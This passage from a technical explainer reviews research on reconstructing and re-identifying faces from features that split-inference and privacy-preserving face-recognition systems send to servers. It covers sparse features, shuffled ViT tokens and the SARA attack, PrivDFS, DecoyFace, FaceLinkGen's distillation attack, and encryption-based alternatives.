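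Hoefler and colleagues ran two attacks on each version of the features, a search over pixels that favours smooth images and a decoder trained on auxiliary photos. The photos came from FaceScrub. FaceNet compared each reconstruction with one other photo of each of 211 people, so a random guess would be right 0.47% of the time.

| What the phone sends | Server's accuracy | SSIM, search | SSIM, decoder | Right person ranked first |
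|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 75.0% | 0.516 | 0.840 | 38.4% |
| Top 5%, values and positions | 74.0% | 0.436 | 0.754 | 24.9% |
| Top 5%, positions only | 63.0% | 0.076 | 0.751 | 24.5% |
| Top 5%, values at random positions | 20.0% | 0.154 | 0.290 | 1.1% |
| Random positions only | 18.0% | 0.143 | 0.276 | 0.6% |

The decoder performed almost as well when the phone withheld every value. When the phone sent the values but scrambled their positions, the decoder did little better than with random positions. To check whether this was because the decoder was designed for grids, Hoefler and colleagues tested two larger networks designed for unordered lists of values. On photos of objects, these networks did no better than always guessing the average image.

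Some people in the photo list also appeared, in other pictures, in the decoder's training data. When the researchers removed this overlap, the positions alone still identified 20.8% of the faces, about 44 times chance. All these rates are probably higher because the server's task was to name people and the researchers had trained the network on everyone in the dataset, which encouraged its features to preserve identity. Features for a makeup recommender might preserve less.

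### What leaks as the features get sparser

The leak shrinks much more slowly than the amount of data sent. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photos of objects, the decoder's SSIM was 0.559 with all features, 0.428 with only the positions of the top 5%, and 0.349 with only the positions of the top 2%, which took 0.141 bits per feature value. Random positions gave 0.142, roughly what an attacker gets without any information about the photo. Relative to that baseline, the top 2% positions preserved about half of the original leak with less than a hundredth of the original data.

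The search attack missed nearly all of this, reaching an SSIM of 0.076 on the face positions compared with 0.751 for the decoder. A company that tested its system only with a search would have concluded that the positions were harmless. Matching a list of ones and zeros gives a search little guidance. Hoefler and colleagues leave open whether a search through a face generator would do better. The decoder needed few photos to beat the search. On TinyImageNet, it reached an SSIM of 0.173 with 100 auxiliary images and 0.414 with 100,000, compared with 0.059 for the search.

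The information is in the combination of filter and position. When Hoefler and colleagues shuffled the channels but left each grid intact, the SSIM fell to 0.136, and when they shuffled the positions within each grid, it fell to 0.132. The positions therefore contain more than an outline of the face. Sending only the number of kept values in each channel gave an SSIM of 0.158. This suggests that the pattern of missing channels in a system like DISCO reveals little by itself, although the remaining channels reveal a lot. Hoefler and colleagues did not test removing whole channels.

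Neither obvious fix works well. If the phone randomises the positions for each photo, they no longer leak information about it, but the server can't use the features. If the phone always keeps the same positions, they reveal nothing about the photo, but the feature values still leak information. With an unmodified server, fixed positions gave 11% accuracy at 3.2 bits per feature value, while photo-dependent positions gave 44% at 0.47 bits.

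### Vision transformers and shuffled tokens

Vision transformers (ViTs), a newer type of vision network, offer another way to send less. A ViT cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a vector called a token. ViT-B/16, a widely used model, cuts a photo of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each patch by 768 numbers. An additional classification token collects the information the network uses for its answer.

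With token reduction, the device drops some of the image's tokens after each block of the network or merges similar ones. Researchers developed it to save computation, but dropping a token might also remove private information. Token shuffling sends every token in random order. A set of 196 tokens has 196! possible orders, a number with 366 digits, so an attacker can't try them all.

A convolutional network could not work with shuffled features, because its filters combine neighbouring values. A transformer block uses attention, which computes each new token as a weighted sum over all the tokens:

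new token i = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a vector computed from token j, and the weight wᵢⱼ depends on how well tokens i and j match. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, and the other operations in the block treat each token separately. If the phone shuffles the tokens, the block therefore returns the same results in the shuffled order:

Enc(P·Z) = P·Enc(Z)

Here Z is the list of tokens, P is the shuffle, and Enc is the transformer's blocks, which the server can run in split inference. *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) proved the formula and extended it to training. In the paper's test, a ViT classified CIFAR-10 photos with 97.65% accuracy with or without shuffling the tokens.

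The network still needs the position of each patch, because recognizing a face depends on how its features are arranged. The device supplies this by adding a positional embedding, a learned vector for each place in the image, to each token before the first block. Xu and colleagues note that the device does this before the shuffle. Each shuffled token therefore still carries information about its original position, which lets the server process the tokens correctly but also lets an attacker undo the shuffle.

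Early tests suggested that shuffling tokens protects against reconstruction. *Visual Transformer Meets CutMix for Improved Accuracy, Communication Efficiency, and Data Privacy* (2022) reported that shuffling made reconstructions much worse and lowered accuracy slightly. Xu and colleagues combined shuffling with random noise on CelebA faces. The SSIM of the reconstructions fell from 0.457 with noise alone to 0.167 with both, while accuracy stayed at 88.8%. In 2025, *DRAG* also found that the tokens' independence of order strongly affects how well attacks work.

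### SARA: putting the tokens back

Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi (2026), in *Position Matters*, tested whether shuffling tokens removes information or only breaks decoders that expect a fixed order. An ordinary convolutional decoder reached an average SSIM of 0.700 on ViT-B/16 tokens in their original order and 0.246 on shuffled ones. They then trained networks to predict each token's original position. A linear predictor was almost always right at early cuts and much less accurate at deeper ones, but a small transformer that processes all the tokens together stayed accurate throughout.

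Their attack, the Spatially Aligned Reconstruction Attack (SARA), has three stages:

1. The position predictor gives each received token a probability for each of the 196 places. The attacker puts the token in its likeliest place. If two tokens claim the same place, the more confident prediction wins, and places without a token get zeros.
2. A masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill gaps, estimates the missing tokens from the others. The attacker trains it by replacing random tokens with zeros in complete sets of features.
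3. A convolutional decoder turns the completed grid into an image.

The attacker needs only the encoder and a set of photos, because they can shuffle the photos' tokens themselves and record the correct order. Leggio and colleagues trained SARA on a quarter of ImageNet's training images, far more than the 4,096 pairs FIA-Flow needed.

When the device only shuffled the tokens, SARA's reconstructions were about as good as those from unshuffled tokens at many of the cuts. Token reduction worked better. For each cut, Leggio and colleagues chose the amount of reduction that best balanced the server's accuracy against the attacker's difficulty. With four blocks on the device, for example, random dropping left 36 of the 196 patch tokens. For ViT-B/16, reduction substantially weakened the attack only at the later cuts. For MAE-B/16, which has the same design but was first trained to fill in missing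 patches, the SSIM stayed above 0.5 at every cut. Attention probably helps the attacker here, because the remaining tokens take up some of a token's content before the device drops it.

Leggio and colleagues kept the early blocks of MAE-B/16 frozen and adapted only the last block and the output layer, so that one client encoder could serve different server tasks. The development scenario calls for this kind of general-purpose network, and MAE-B/16 leaked the most.

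These tests used photos of objects and scenes, and no face recogniser. To identify a face, an attacker may not need to restore the order of the tokens. The server's layers can answer questions from shuffled tokens, so an attacker could train another transformer to predict an identity embedding from them. Xiao and colleagues' attack on ordinary features worked similarly. Leggio and colleagues didn't try this on shuffled tokens, but shuffling gives no obvious protection against it.

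### Removing the positional embeddings

Leggio and colleagues also propose a defence that changes only the device's part of the network. They copy the client encoder, remove its positional embeddings and retrain the copy so that the whole network gives the same answers as before. The server's layers stay frozen, although gradients pass back through them. They train one block at a time, with 50 passes through ImageNet for each, and need no labels. The device then shuffles the tokens before sending them.

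They retrained all of SARA against the new encoder, which makes this an adaptive test. The SSIM was:

| Blocks on the device | ViT-B/16: SSIM | ViT-B/16: accuracy | MAE-B/16: SSIM | MAE-B/16: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.370 | 78.3% | 0.384 | 62.6% |
| 4 | 0.385 | 80.9% | 0.419 | 66.6% |
| 6 | 0.378 | 81.4% | 0.498 | 70.7% |
| 8 | 0.355 | 81.3% | 0.501 | 72.0% |

The paper describes the loss of accuracy as small, which seems fair for ViT-B/16 but less so for MAE-B/16 at early cuts. The undefended network has the same accuracy wherever the company cuts it, so given the spread from 62.6% to 72.0% across cuts, the defence probably lowered accuracy by at least nine points with two blocks on the device. An early cut leaves few blocks that can adapt.

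MAE-B/16 also leaked more as the cut moved deeper, because its original training encourages it to encode how patches fit together. Leggio and colleagues therefore added a simulated position predictor and trained the encoder to defeat it. This kept the SSIM for MAE-B/16 at or below 0.390 with almost no change in accuracy. For ViT-B/16 it lowered the SSIM to between 0.211 and 0.290 but reduced accuracy by 6 to 13 points, and training became unstable with ten blocks on the device. They kept the simpler version, without the predictor, as their main defence.

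Even if the positional embeddings were removed perfectly, an attacker could still try to put the tokens back in order, because each token describes what is in its patch and the eyes in a portrait belong above the mouth. SARA's decoder also uses squared error and no strong image generator, so an attacker could probably do better than the scores in the table.

### PrivDFS: one photo, several servers

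*PrivDFS* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) keeps all the information but gives no server all of it. The phone runs a small convolutional encoder and turns the features into several shares, one for each server. Each server runs its own network on its share and returns a partial result, and the phone combines these into the answer. The servers never exchange anything with each other.

In the first version, from August 2025, the phone made the shares with a fixed sequence of steps that included permuting channels, adding noise and rearranging patches. Each server ran a ResNet-18. The attacker trained a diffusion model, using public photos similar to the users', to reconstruct photos from the shares of the servers the attacker controlled.

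| System | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: SSIM | CelebA: accuracy | CelebA: SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split inference | 96.79% | 0.952 | 91.31% | 0.840 |
| Channels divided at random | 94.33% | 0.888 | 91.27% | 0.710 |
| PrivDFS, attacker controls 1 of 3 servers | 92.53% | 0.432 | 90.81% | 0.129 |
| PrivDFS, attacker controls 3 of 6 servers | 92.43% | 0.436 | 90.71% | 0.134 |

The second row is the fairest test of whether keeping any one server from seeing everything helps. Simply dividing the channels among the servers barely hindered the attacker. Most of PrivDFS's protection came from the scrambling. When Liu and colleagues did not rearrange the patches, the SSIM on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.432 to 0.909 and accuracy rose to 96.37%. SARA has since shown that an attacker can learn to undo one kind of rearrangement, but nobody seems to have tried such an attack on PrivDFS.

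The very low CelebA scores also need care, because the attack itself may have failed. Its reconstructions had a PSNR of 8.9 dB, so a typical pixel was wrong by more than a third of the range from black to white, and a plain mid-grey image might have come closer.

To show that a share is useless alone, Liu and colleagues tested each of the three servers' answers separately. The answers were right 10.8%, 8.5% and 10.4% of the time, about the same as the 10% expected from guessing. But the servers' networks were trained only to contribute to a joint answer. Training a new classifier on one share would show whether the share itself reveals the class.

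### Hardened and keyed versions

PrivDFS-AT, one of two variants designed for stronger attackers, adds adversarial training against reconstruction by attackers who have photos from the same source as the users'. It lowered the SSIM of reconstructions from 0.472 to 0.268 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.159 to 0.111 on CelebA, and reduced accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Like other adversarially trained encoders, it is vulnerable to an attacker who keeps training after the company has stopped.

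PrivDFS-KD uses a key to make shares differently for each user, so that an inversion model trained for one key fails on the others. Against an attacker with the whole training set, the SSIM was 0.77 when the attacker had trained with the right key and 0.19 otherwise. The 0.77 suggests that the features an attacker captures still contain most of the picture, and that the protection depends on keeping the key secret.

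The scheme can use only a few secret keys because accuracy falls as the number of keys grows. With ResNet-18 on the servers, it fell from 91.11% with two keys to 85.02% with sixteen, and larger server networks recovered about 1.6 points of that loss. If a company assigned sixteen keys at random, an attacker would need to open about 54 accounts on average to collect them all. The attacker could then train an inversion model for each key and run a stolen share through all sixteen.

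Liu and colleagues also report that PrivDFS reduces the phone's computation by a factor of 70 on CIFAR-10 and nearly 100 on CelebA, compared with ordinary split inference that is split deep enough to make reconstructions about as poor. On CelebA, the phone performs 47 million operations with PrivDFS and 4.39 billion with the deep split. An ordinary shallow split would also need little computation on the phone, but it would leak far more. With PrivDFS, the service has to run three or more complete networks for each photo.

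A November 2025 revision replaces the sequence of steps with learned binary masks, which assign each server a sparse and largely separate part of the features. It also covers vision transformers and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the SSIM falls from 0.963 to 0.260 while accuracy stays within 1% of ordinary split inference, a better trade-off than the first version's. If the masks are the same for every photo, the positions reveal nothing, but Hoefler and colleagues' test of a fixed list suggests the values may still leak information.

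### Will the servers stay apart?

PrivDFS assumes that most of its servers are honest and do not pool their shares. Secret sharing has long relied on a similar assumption. To share the number 7 between two servers, a phone picks a random number, say 52, and sends 52 to one server and 55 to the other. The servers work modulo 100, so 52 + 55 = 7. Neither number alone gives any information about the secret. *Silent Guardians* (2026) explains that the assumption is unavoidable because two servers that compare their shares can always recover the secret.

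PrivDFS makes the same assumption but lacks the same guarantee, because its shares come from the photo itself and a single share can leak information about it. *Split Happens* (2025) uses a cryptographic alternative to train a split network. The client secret-shares what it sends between two independently hosted servers, which compute on the shares. These servers must not collude either, but if they are honest, they can infer much less than the servers in PrivDFS.

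Supporters of the non-collusion assumption point to law and commercial interest. *P²RAG* (2026) cites an older Microsoft statement that collusion may be illegal, too costly or against the parties' business interests, and that separate attackers who break into separate systems may have no chance to coordinate. *MORSE* (2024) argues that a cloud provider that showed its share to a rival would give the rival evidence of a data leak, which the rival could use to sue it and win its customers. Some products do divide trust, such as Signal's system for recovering account data, which uses secure hardware from different manufacturers so that a flaw in one is not enough to break it.

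Other papers are more cautious about assuming that servers won't collude. *Private Queries on Public Certificate Transparency Data* (2019) calls two non-colluding servers "perhaps unrealistic in many domains" and accepts them only because its setting has competing companies. *Private Aggregate Queries to Untrusted Databases* (2024) notes that known countermeasures don't cover collusion through unknown channels outside the protocol.

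The makeup recommender fits the sceptics' description better because the company, not Alice, chooses the servers. Renting machines from three rival cloud providers does not create three independent parties, because the company holds the passwords to all three accounts. The rivalry that *MORSE* describes restrains the providers, who are not the main threat. An outside organisation with its own reasons to protect Alice would have to run some of the servers, and someone would have to pay it to run a whole network on every photo.

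The assumption must also hold for as long as anyone stores the shares. Two operators who compete today may merge later, or one intruder may break into both. Liu and colleagues tested attackers who control up to half of the servers, and the SSIM hardly changed between one server of three and three of six. If the servers together hold enough to perform the task almost as well as ordinary split inference, an attacker with all the shares probably has enough to rebuild the face too.

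### What the server has to change

The approaches differ greatly in what they ask of the downstream model, f:

| Approach | Downstream model | Client encoder | Loss of accuracy in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% of features | Unchanged | Unchanged | About 1 point on faces |
| Shuffled tokens | Unchanged | Unchanged | None |
| Dropped or merged tokens | Unchanged | Unchanged | Grows with the number removed |
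| Shuffling without positional embeddings | Unchanged | Retrained through the server's layers | Small for ViT-B/16, larger for MAE-B/16 at early cuts |
| PrivDFS | A new network for each server | New, trained together with the servers' networks | 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CelebA (first version) |

The methods at the top of the table suit a service that is already running, since Alice's phone can apply them without the company's help. They also protect her least, because features that an unmodified server can still read have kept nearly all their original information, and an attacker can train a decoder to read them too.

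Leggio and colleagues' encoder is a compromise. A company can send it to customers without changing its servers, which can go on supporting older apps. But the company must still know the task, because the training compares the answers of the old and new networks. PrivDFS requires the most, because the company has to train the encoder and all the server networks together for each architecture. Its first version handles only classification. A company can't train the networks before it has chosen a task, so PrivDFS doesn't suit one that wants to collect features first.

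## Face recognition, where identity is the task: DecoyFace and FaceLinkGen

The makeup recommender works without identifying Alice, so its designers can at least try to remove her identity from the features. A bank that lets her log in with her face has to confirm that she is Alice. Researchers in privacy-preserving face recognition therefore want the server to verify her identity without revealing her appearance to it.

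Alice enrols by sending a photo, or features made from it. The server's network turns this into an identity embedding and stores it. When she logs in later, the network computes a new embedding and accepts her if it points in nearly the same direction as the stored one. The attacker still wants a picture of her face. But the defender can no longer remove her identity from the features, because the server would then reject her.

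### Removing what people see and keeping what machines use

Earlier systems, like the first stage of InfoDecom, remove the coarse patterns that people rely on and leave the fine ones for the server's network. *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Using Random Frequency Components* (Mi, Huang and colleagues, 2023) presents PartialFace, which splits a photo into 64 wave patterns, deletes the ten strongest and sends nine of the other 54. The phone picks one of six fixed sets of nine at random and reorders it. *Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition Using Trainable Feature Subtraction* (Mi, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes MinusFace, which trains a network to redraw the face and keeps only the difference between the photo and the redrawing, spread over 192 channels. Recombined in order, these channels cancel to a blank image. The phone shuffles them first, which prevents the cancellation and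 produces a picture of coloured patches from which a recogniser can learn to identify faces.

PartialFace and MinusFace lose little accuracy. On IJB-C, a large collection of photos and video frames, with the threshold set to wrongly accept one pair of strangers in 10,000, PartialFace accepts 94.93% of pairs showing the same person and MinusFace accepts 94.70%. The same recogniser without protection accepts 95.60%.

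### How DecoyFace works

An attacker who gets a blurred or broken face can tell that a defence is present, and may build a better attack. Ren, He and colleagues (2026), four of whom had earlier developed the FIA-Flow attack, therefore designed *DecoyFace* to give the attacker a convincing picture of the wrong person. Crafter also steers attackers towards a stranger, but it needs a long search for each photo, whereas DecoyFace swaps parts of the features with a few matrix operations.

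The system cuts a face recogniser after its second stage, where the features consist of 64 channels of 56 by 56 values. Before the service opens, the company finds out which mixtures of channels matter most for reconstruction:

1. It trains a decoder on the ordinary features of CelebA photos.
2. For each photo, it calculates how the decoder's error changes with each feature value, and averages the results within each channel. This gives 64 numbers per photo.
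3. It collects these lists for many photos and finds the 32 directions along which they vary most. A direction here is a weighted mixture of the 64 channels.

Ren and colleagues perturbed the features by the same amount along these 32 directions and outside them. The reconstructed image changed much more when the perturbation was along these directions.

When Alice logs in, her phone combines her features, z_A, with those of a decoy, Bob, z_B:

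1. It takes the sensitive part of Bob's features, P·z_B, and discards Alice's.
2. It divides the rest of Alice's features, (I − P)·z_A, into 16 groups of four channels and keeps three groups chosen at random.
3. It fills the other 13 groups with the matching channels of strangers from a bank of 5,000 CelebA faces. Between 8 and 12 of these groups share two to four strangers, so that the mixture looks less patchy. The phone also normalises every group, so that differences in strength do not give away its source.
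4. It adds Bob's sensitive part to the mixture, n, and multiplies everything by a random power of two, s, between 1/8 and 8.

Only 12 of the 64 channels therefore come from Alice, and these have already lost their sensitive part. The phone sends s·(n + P·z_B).

The server applies I − P to what it receives:

(I − P)·s·(n + P·z_B) = s·(I − P)·n + s·(P − P²)·z_B = s·(I − P)·n

Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once (P² = P), so Bob disappears completely. To remove the unknown factor s, the server divides each group by the 95th percentile of its absolute values and multiplies the result by 0.8. Doubling the features also doubles the percentile, so the output stays the same. The server then fills the empty sensitive part with a fixed average from the 5,000 strangers, because its network needs values there.

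A constructed example with two channels shows the cancellation. Suppose the sensitive direction is (0.6, 0.8), Bob's features are (5, 10) and the mixture containing Alice's channels is (4, −3), which has no component in that direction. Adding Bob's sensitive part, (6.6, 8.8), to the mixture gives (10.6, 5.8). The phone multiplies this by s = 2 and sends (21.2, 11.6). The server removes the part along (0.6, 0.8), which is (13.2, 17.6), and gets (8, −6). If it then scales the larger value to 0.8, it gets (0.8, −0.6), whatever the value of s.

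The server's network still has to distinguish Alice from the strangers in the remaining channels. Ren and colleagues train it on millions of such mixtures, using two differently randomised versions of each photo and penalising any difference between their embeddings. The paper doesn't explain how the network tells Alice's channels from the strangers'. The network may learn to discount the bank, which contains the same 5,000 faces every time.

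### What the first tests of DecoyFace found

DecoyFace was right 99.77% of the time on LFW, where the system must decide whether two photos show the same person and guessing scores 50%. On IJB-C it accepted 93.35% of genuine pairs, about two percentage points less than the unprotected recogniser accepted in the MinusFace tests.

Ren and colleagues attacked the features with two decoders, a U-Net (a common image-to-image network) and one that used flow matching, as FIA-Flow does. A face detector found a face in more than 99% of the reconstructions from LFW. A recogniser matched 2.93% of the U-Net's faces and 0.74% of the flow-matching decoder's faces to the right person. When Ren and colleagues attacked the features after the server's own clean-up, the rate was 0.04%.

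The protection depends on a narrow choice. Using CPLFW, a version of LFW with larger differences in pose, they varied the number of groups the phone keeps from the true face:

| Groups kept, out of 16 | Recognition accuracy | Reconstructions matched to the right person |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.98% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 91.15% | 2.63% |
| 4 | 91.17% | 83.48% |

Adding the fourth group hardly changes recognition but exposes most of the faces. Three groups evidently contain nearly all the identity information the server can use, so the U-Net's failure with three groups doesn't mean the information is missing. Random scaling may not protect the faces either, because an attacker can cancel it with the server's own formula, and the U-Net exposed 72.89% of the faces without scaling.

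It is also unclear what data the two decoders were trained on. The paper describes the data as photos paired with the client encoder's output, and its notation refers to ordinary features. A decoder trained on Alice's photos and her protected features should not learn to draw Bob, because the phone picks a new decoy each time and drawing him would only increase the error. A decoder trained on ordinary features would draw Bob, because it would decode the sensitive part as if it were unprotected. If Ren and colleagues trained their decoders that way, the 2.93% and 0.74% figures were not measured against an adaptive attacker.

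### FaceLinkGen: recovering the embedding instead of the picture

The attack in *FaceLinkGen*, by Guo, Qian and colleagues, skips the original picture. It trains a recogniser to read the protected features and then draws a new face from the result. The method is called distillation, because one network learns to imitate another:

1. The attacker makes two copies of a public face recogniser, a teacher and a student. The teacher stays fixed.
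2. They run a public photo, x, through the phone's protection software to get protected features, P(x).
3. The teacher computes the identity embedding of the original photo, t(x), and the student computes one from the protected features, s(P(x)). Training adjusts the student to minimise 1 − cos(s(P(x)), t(x)), which is zero when both vectors point the same way.
4. The attacker feeds Alice's intercepted features to the trained student and passes its embedding to Arc2Face, a public generator that draws a face from an identity embedding.

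The result is a new portrait of the same person, perhaps with a different pose or expression. The student doesn't need to reproduce the background or lighting. It doesn't need Bob's features either, because they don't help predict Alice's embedding.

Guo and colleagues trained the student on photos of 30,000 people and tested it on 2,000 others. They submitted the resulting faces, along with the original photos, to two commercial face-comparison services, Face++ and Amazon, at their strictest settings. The table shows how often each service accepted the two as the same person, with Face++ first:

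| Attack | MinusFace | PartialFace | DecoyFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net trained as in the MinusFace tests | 0% / 0% | 0.8% / 6.4% | not tested |
| Better-trained U-Net | 99.8% / 99.8% | 100% / 100% | 1.4% / 0% |
| Distillation | 98.0% / 99.4% | 99.4% / 99.6% | 81.0% / 74.9% |

DecoyFace misled the decoder, as its designers intended, even though Guo and colleagues' training formula uses protected features as input. Distillation still recovered most identities.

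These acceptance rates compare each generated face with the same photo that the phone had protected, but an attacker usually wants to match Alice to a different photo. When the comparison used a different photo of the same person, Amazon accepted 41.9% of the faces recovered from DecoyFace, 78.4% from MinusFace and 89.0% from PartialFace. Faces generated from the embeddings of unprotected photos reached 92.6%, which is roughly the best this method could achieve. DecoyFace therefore lowered the risk by about half, much less than its original tests suggested. On 200 computer-generated portraits of people who do not exist, Amazon accepted 41.5% and Face++ 66.0% of the faces recovered from DecoyFace.

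The student can also be used to infer gender and age. Guo and colleagues added a small classifier to it and predicted gender from DecoyFace's features with 89.39% accuracy, compared with 94.29% from the original photos. The average error in predicted age was 5.66 years, compared with 4.40 from the original photos.

Because DecoyFace's code was not public, Guo and colleagues rebuilt the system from the paper with a tool for replicating machine-learning research, and attacked that version. Under the U-Net attack, their version exposed 2.61% of the identities, compared with 2.93% for the original, and the detector found a face in 99.99% of the reconstructions, compared with 99.88%. The average similarity between the reconstruction and the true face was slightly higher, at 0.081 compared with 0.027.

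The match is close, but all four published comparisons concern resistance to the U-Net. Guo and colleagues give no recognition accuracy for their rebuilt system, and they used a larger recogniser than Ren and colleagues did. If the rebuilt system kept more of Alice's identity than the original, the attack would look stronger than it should. The original must keep a fair amount, though, because its server verifies faces almost perfectly on LFW. Ren and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

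### Why MinusFace and PartialFace had looked safe

The better-trained U-Net in the table uses only standard components. Guo and colleagues started with the network from the MinusFace tests, trained it by ordinary stochastic gradient descent, and got almost uniform images. They then added instance normalisation, which gives each channel of each image the same mean and spread, and the network produced blurred faces like those in the original papers. When they also switched to AdamW, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, the faces were clear.

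In an appendix to the MinusFace paper, Mi and colleagues had criticised their predecessors for the same mistake, explaining that several defences had seemed to resist reconstruction because their developers trained decoders on too few faces, or with settings that kept training from converging. Mi and colleagues trained their own decoder on 1.3 million faces and recovered the images those defences were meant to hide. When the same decoder failed against MinusFace, they took this as evidence of strong protection. A control test would not have exposed their mistake, because the decoder had worked well on other systems.

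Ren and colleagues' results for MinusFace lie between these extremes. Their U-Net exposed 83.61% of the faces on LFW and their flow-matching decoder 38.28%, yet they list MinusFace among the defences that protect privacy. *Privacy-preserving Adversarial Facial Features* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents AdvFace, which shifts features in the direction that most increases a simulated decoder's error. When Ren and colleagues tested AdvFace, both decoders exposed every face, although they had to rebuild this defence from its description too.

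In some cases, distillation needs fewer examples than a decoder. Against MinusFace, it did much better than the U-Net decoder until the attacker had photos of about 2,000 people, at which point both attacks came close to their maximum.

### Why identity stays open without a key

PartialFace, MinusFace and DecoyFace randomise their protection, but none of them gives Alice a secret. The server has to recognise her without knowing which shuffle or decoy her phone picked. It therefore needs a network that turns protected features into similar embeddings for all her photos and different ones for other people.

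Anyone who can run the phone's software can train a network to do the same, as Guo and colleagues did. The 192! possible channel orders in MinusFace don't prevent this, because the server's own recogniser works without the order, so an attacker doesn't have to guess it. Ren and colleagues' matrix P isn't secret, because every phone needs it to insert the decoy.

An honest-but-curious server needs even less effort, because its network already outputs an identity embedding at every login. Ren and colleagues tried to reconstruct faces from the features just before that network but did not test the embedding itself. Mi and colleagues tested embeddings in the PartialFace paper, but their reconstructions were blurred, and they argued that embeddings are too compact for good recovery. Generators have since improved, and Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025), in *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy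 Extractors*, cite attacks on unprotected embeddings with success rates above 90%.

Guo and colleagues found a similar overlap from the opposite direction by attacking four tools that alter photos to mislead face recognisers, as Fawkes and LowKey do. After training on 2,048 altered photos, their recogniser looked for each person among 107,676 images, with either the query or the stored photo altered. It ranked the right person first in 48.4% to 89.6% of cases, compared with at most 3.6% before training. The features that people use to recognise a face evidently also contain much of what a recogniser needs. In DecoyFace, the features that a recogniser needs seem to contain much of what people use. Calmon and colleagues' theorem does not help here, because the server needs the same information that is meant to be secret.

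### What a key changes

Guo and colleagues suggest mixing a secret key into the conversion. Suppose Alice's phone computes her embedding, e, and multiplies it by a secret rotation matrix, R. A rotation leaves the angle between two vectors unchanged:

(R·e₁)·(R·e₂) = e₁·e₂

The server can therefore compare Alice's login with her enrolment as before. An attacker can produce examples with their own rotation but not with Alice's, so a student model trained on them would give wrong results on her embedding.

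This makes the face one of two authentication factors, and Alice has to enrol again if she loses the key. The server also can't search a database for an unknown face, because every record uses a different rotation. Rotation alone is fairly weak, since an attacker with a few hundred pairs of Alice's photos and protected embeddings could calculate R for an embedding of a few hundred numbers. The phone also has to run the whole recogniser to get e, so this is no longer split inference.

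### Matching and recognising encrypted faces

Homomorphic encryption lets a server add and multiply numbers that it can't read, and only the holder of the key can decrypt the result. *Secure Face Matching Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2018) uses it to compare an encrypted embedding with encrypted records. Comparing embeddings takes few operations, so it can be fast even under encryption. *IDFace* (Kim et al., 2025) searches a million encrypted records in 126 milliseconds, about twice the time for unencrypted ones. *Lightweight, Practical Encrypted Face Recognition with GPU Support* (2026) reports searches of up to 32,768 records in under a second, with lower memory use on both the phone and the server. These methods encrypt only the comparison, so Alice's phone must still compute the embedding.

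*CryptoFace* (Ao and Boddeti, 2025) encrypts the photo itself, so the server can run the recogniser too. Alice's phone creates the keys and sends an encrypted photo, and the server computes everything on encrypted numbers. The server can only add and multiply these numbers, so *CryptoFace* replaces the network's usual activation functions with quadratic polynomials. Each successive multiplication also uses up part of an encrypted number's capacity, and restoring that capacity, called bootstrapping, is very slow. *CryptoFace* therefore cuts the photo into patches of 32 by 32 pixels and gives each patch its own shallow network, which needs only one bootstrapping step. The server runs these networks in parallel and adds up their outputs.

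CryptoFace still took 1,364 seconds to recognise one face in a photo of 64 by 64 pixels and 1,446 seconds, about 24 minutes, at 128 by 128. The server needed about 270 gigabytes of memory. The most accurate of the earlier encrypted networks adapted for comparison took 9,845 seconds for the smaller photo. CryptoFace was also less accurate than DecoyFace, averaging 91.46% at the larger size on five standard test sets, compared with about 95.9%. Guo and colleagues argue that modern computers make the overhead of encryption acceptable and cite a time of 2.83 milliseconds per pair of faces. That figure comes from work on protecting stored templates, which takes far less computation than running a recogniser on an encrypted photo.

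In CryptoFace, only the phone can decrypt the answer, so a bank would need another safeguard against a phone that falsely reports a match. The answer is the distance between the two embeddings minus a threshold, so whoever holds the phone learns how close each attempt came. *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results* (2026) describes attacks that rebuild an encrypted template, and then a face, even from accept-or-reject answers. Limiting login attempts would presumably slow such attacks.

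Encryption also fails if a thief steals the key along with the data. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore work on fuzzy extractors, which protect stored embeddings without a stored secret, much as hashing protects passwords. A fuzzy extractor turns an embedding into a random-looking value and a helper value. Combining the helper with a second embedding close to the original reproduces the same random-looking value, so the server can compare the two random-looking values without keeping the embedding.

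Existing schemes for the kind of distance that face recognisers use had seemed fairly safe because earlier attacks had success rates as low as 0.8%. Prabhakar and colleagues' new attack recovered more than 60% of the faces, because the helper value leaks part of the embedding. Their replacement, Snapper-FE, resisted all the attacks they tried, and they prove its security under assumptions about how unpredictable embeddings are. It protects embeddings if the database is stolen, but not from a curious server that computes the embedding during a login.

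### What applies to tasks that do not need identity

Guo and colleagues' attack needs only the client software and public photos, so an attacker could also use it on features meant for a makeup recommender or an expression detector. In these applications, randomness that the downstream model can tolerate without a key also gives little protection, because an attacker's network can learn to tolerate it too.

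Unlike a face recognizer, an expression detector doesn't have to tell people apart, so an attack on DecoyFace doesn't prove that every encoder for tasks that don't need identity must leak it.

The remedies for face recognition transfer less easily to other tasks. A secret rotation works because the server compares only two vectors from the same person. A downstream model that serves many users needs their features in a common form, and PrivDFS lost accuracy as the number of keys grew. Encrypted matching is fast because each record needs only a short calculation. For an expression detector, the server would have to run the remaining layers on encrypted features, using the same slow operations that make CryptoFace take more than 20 minutes per face.
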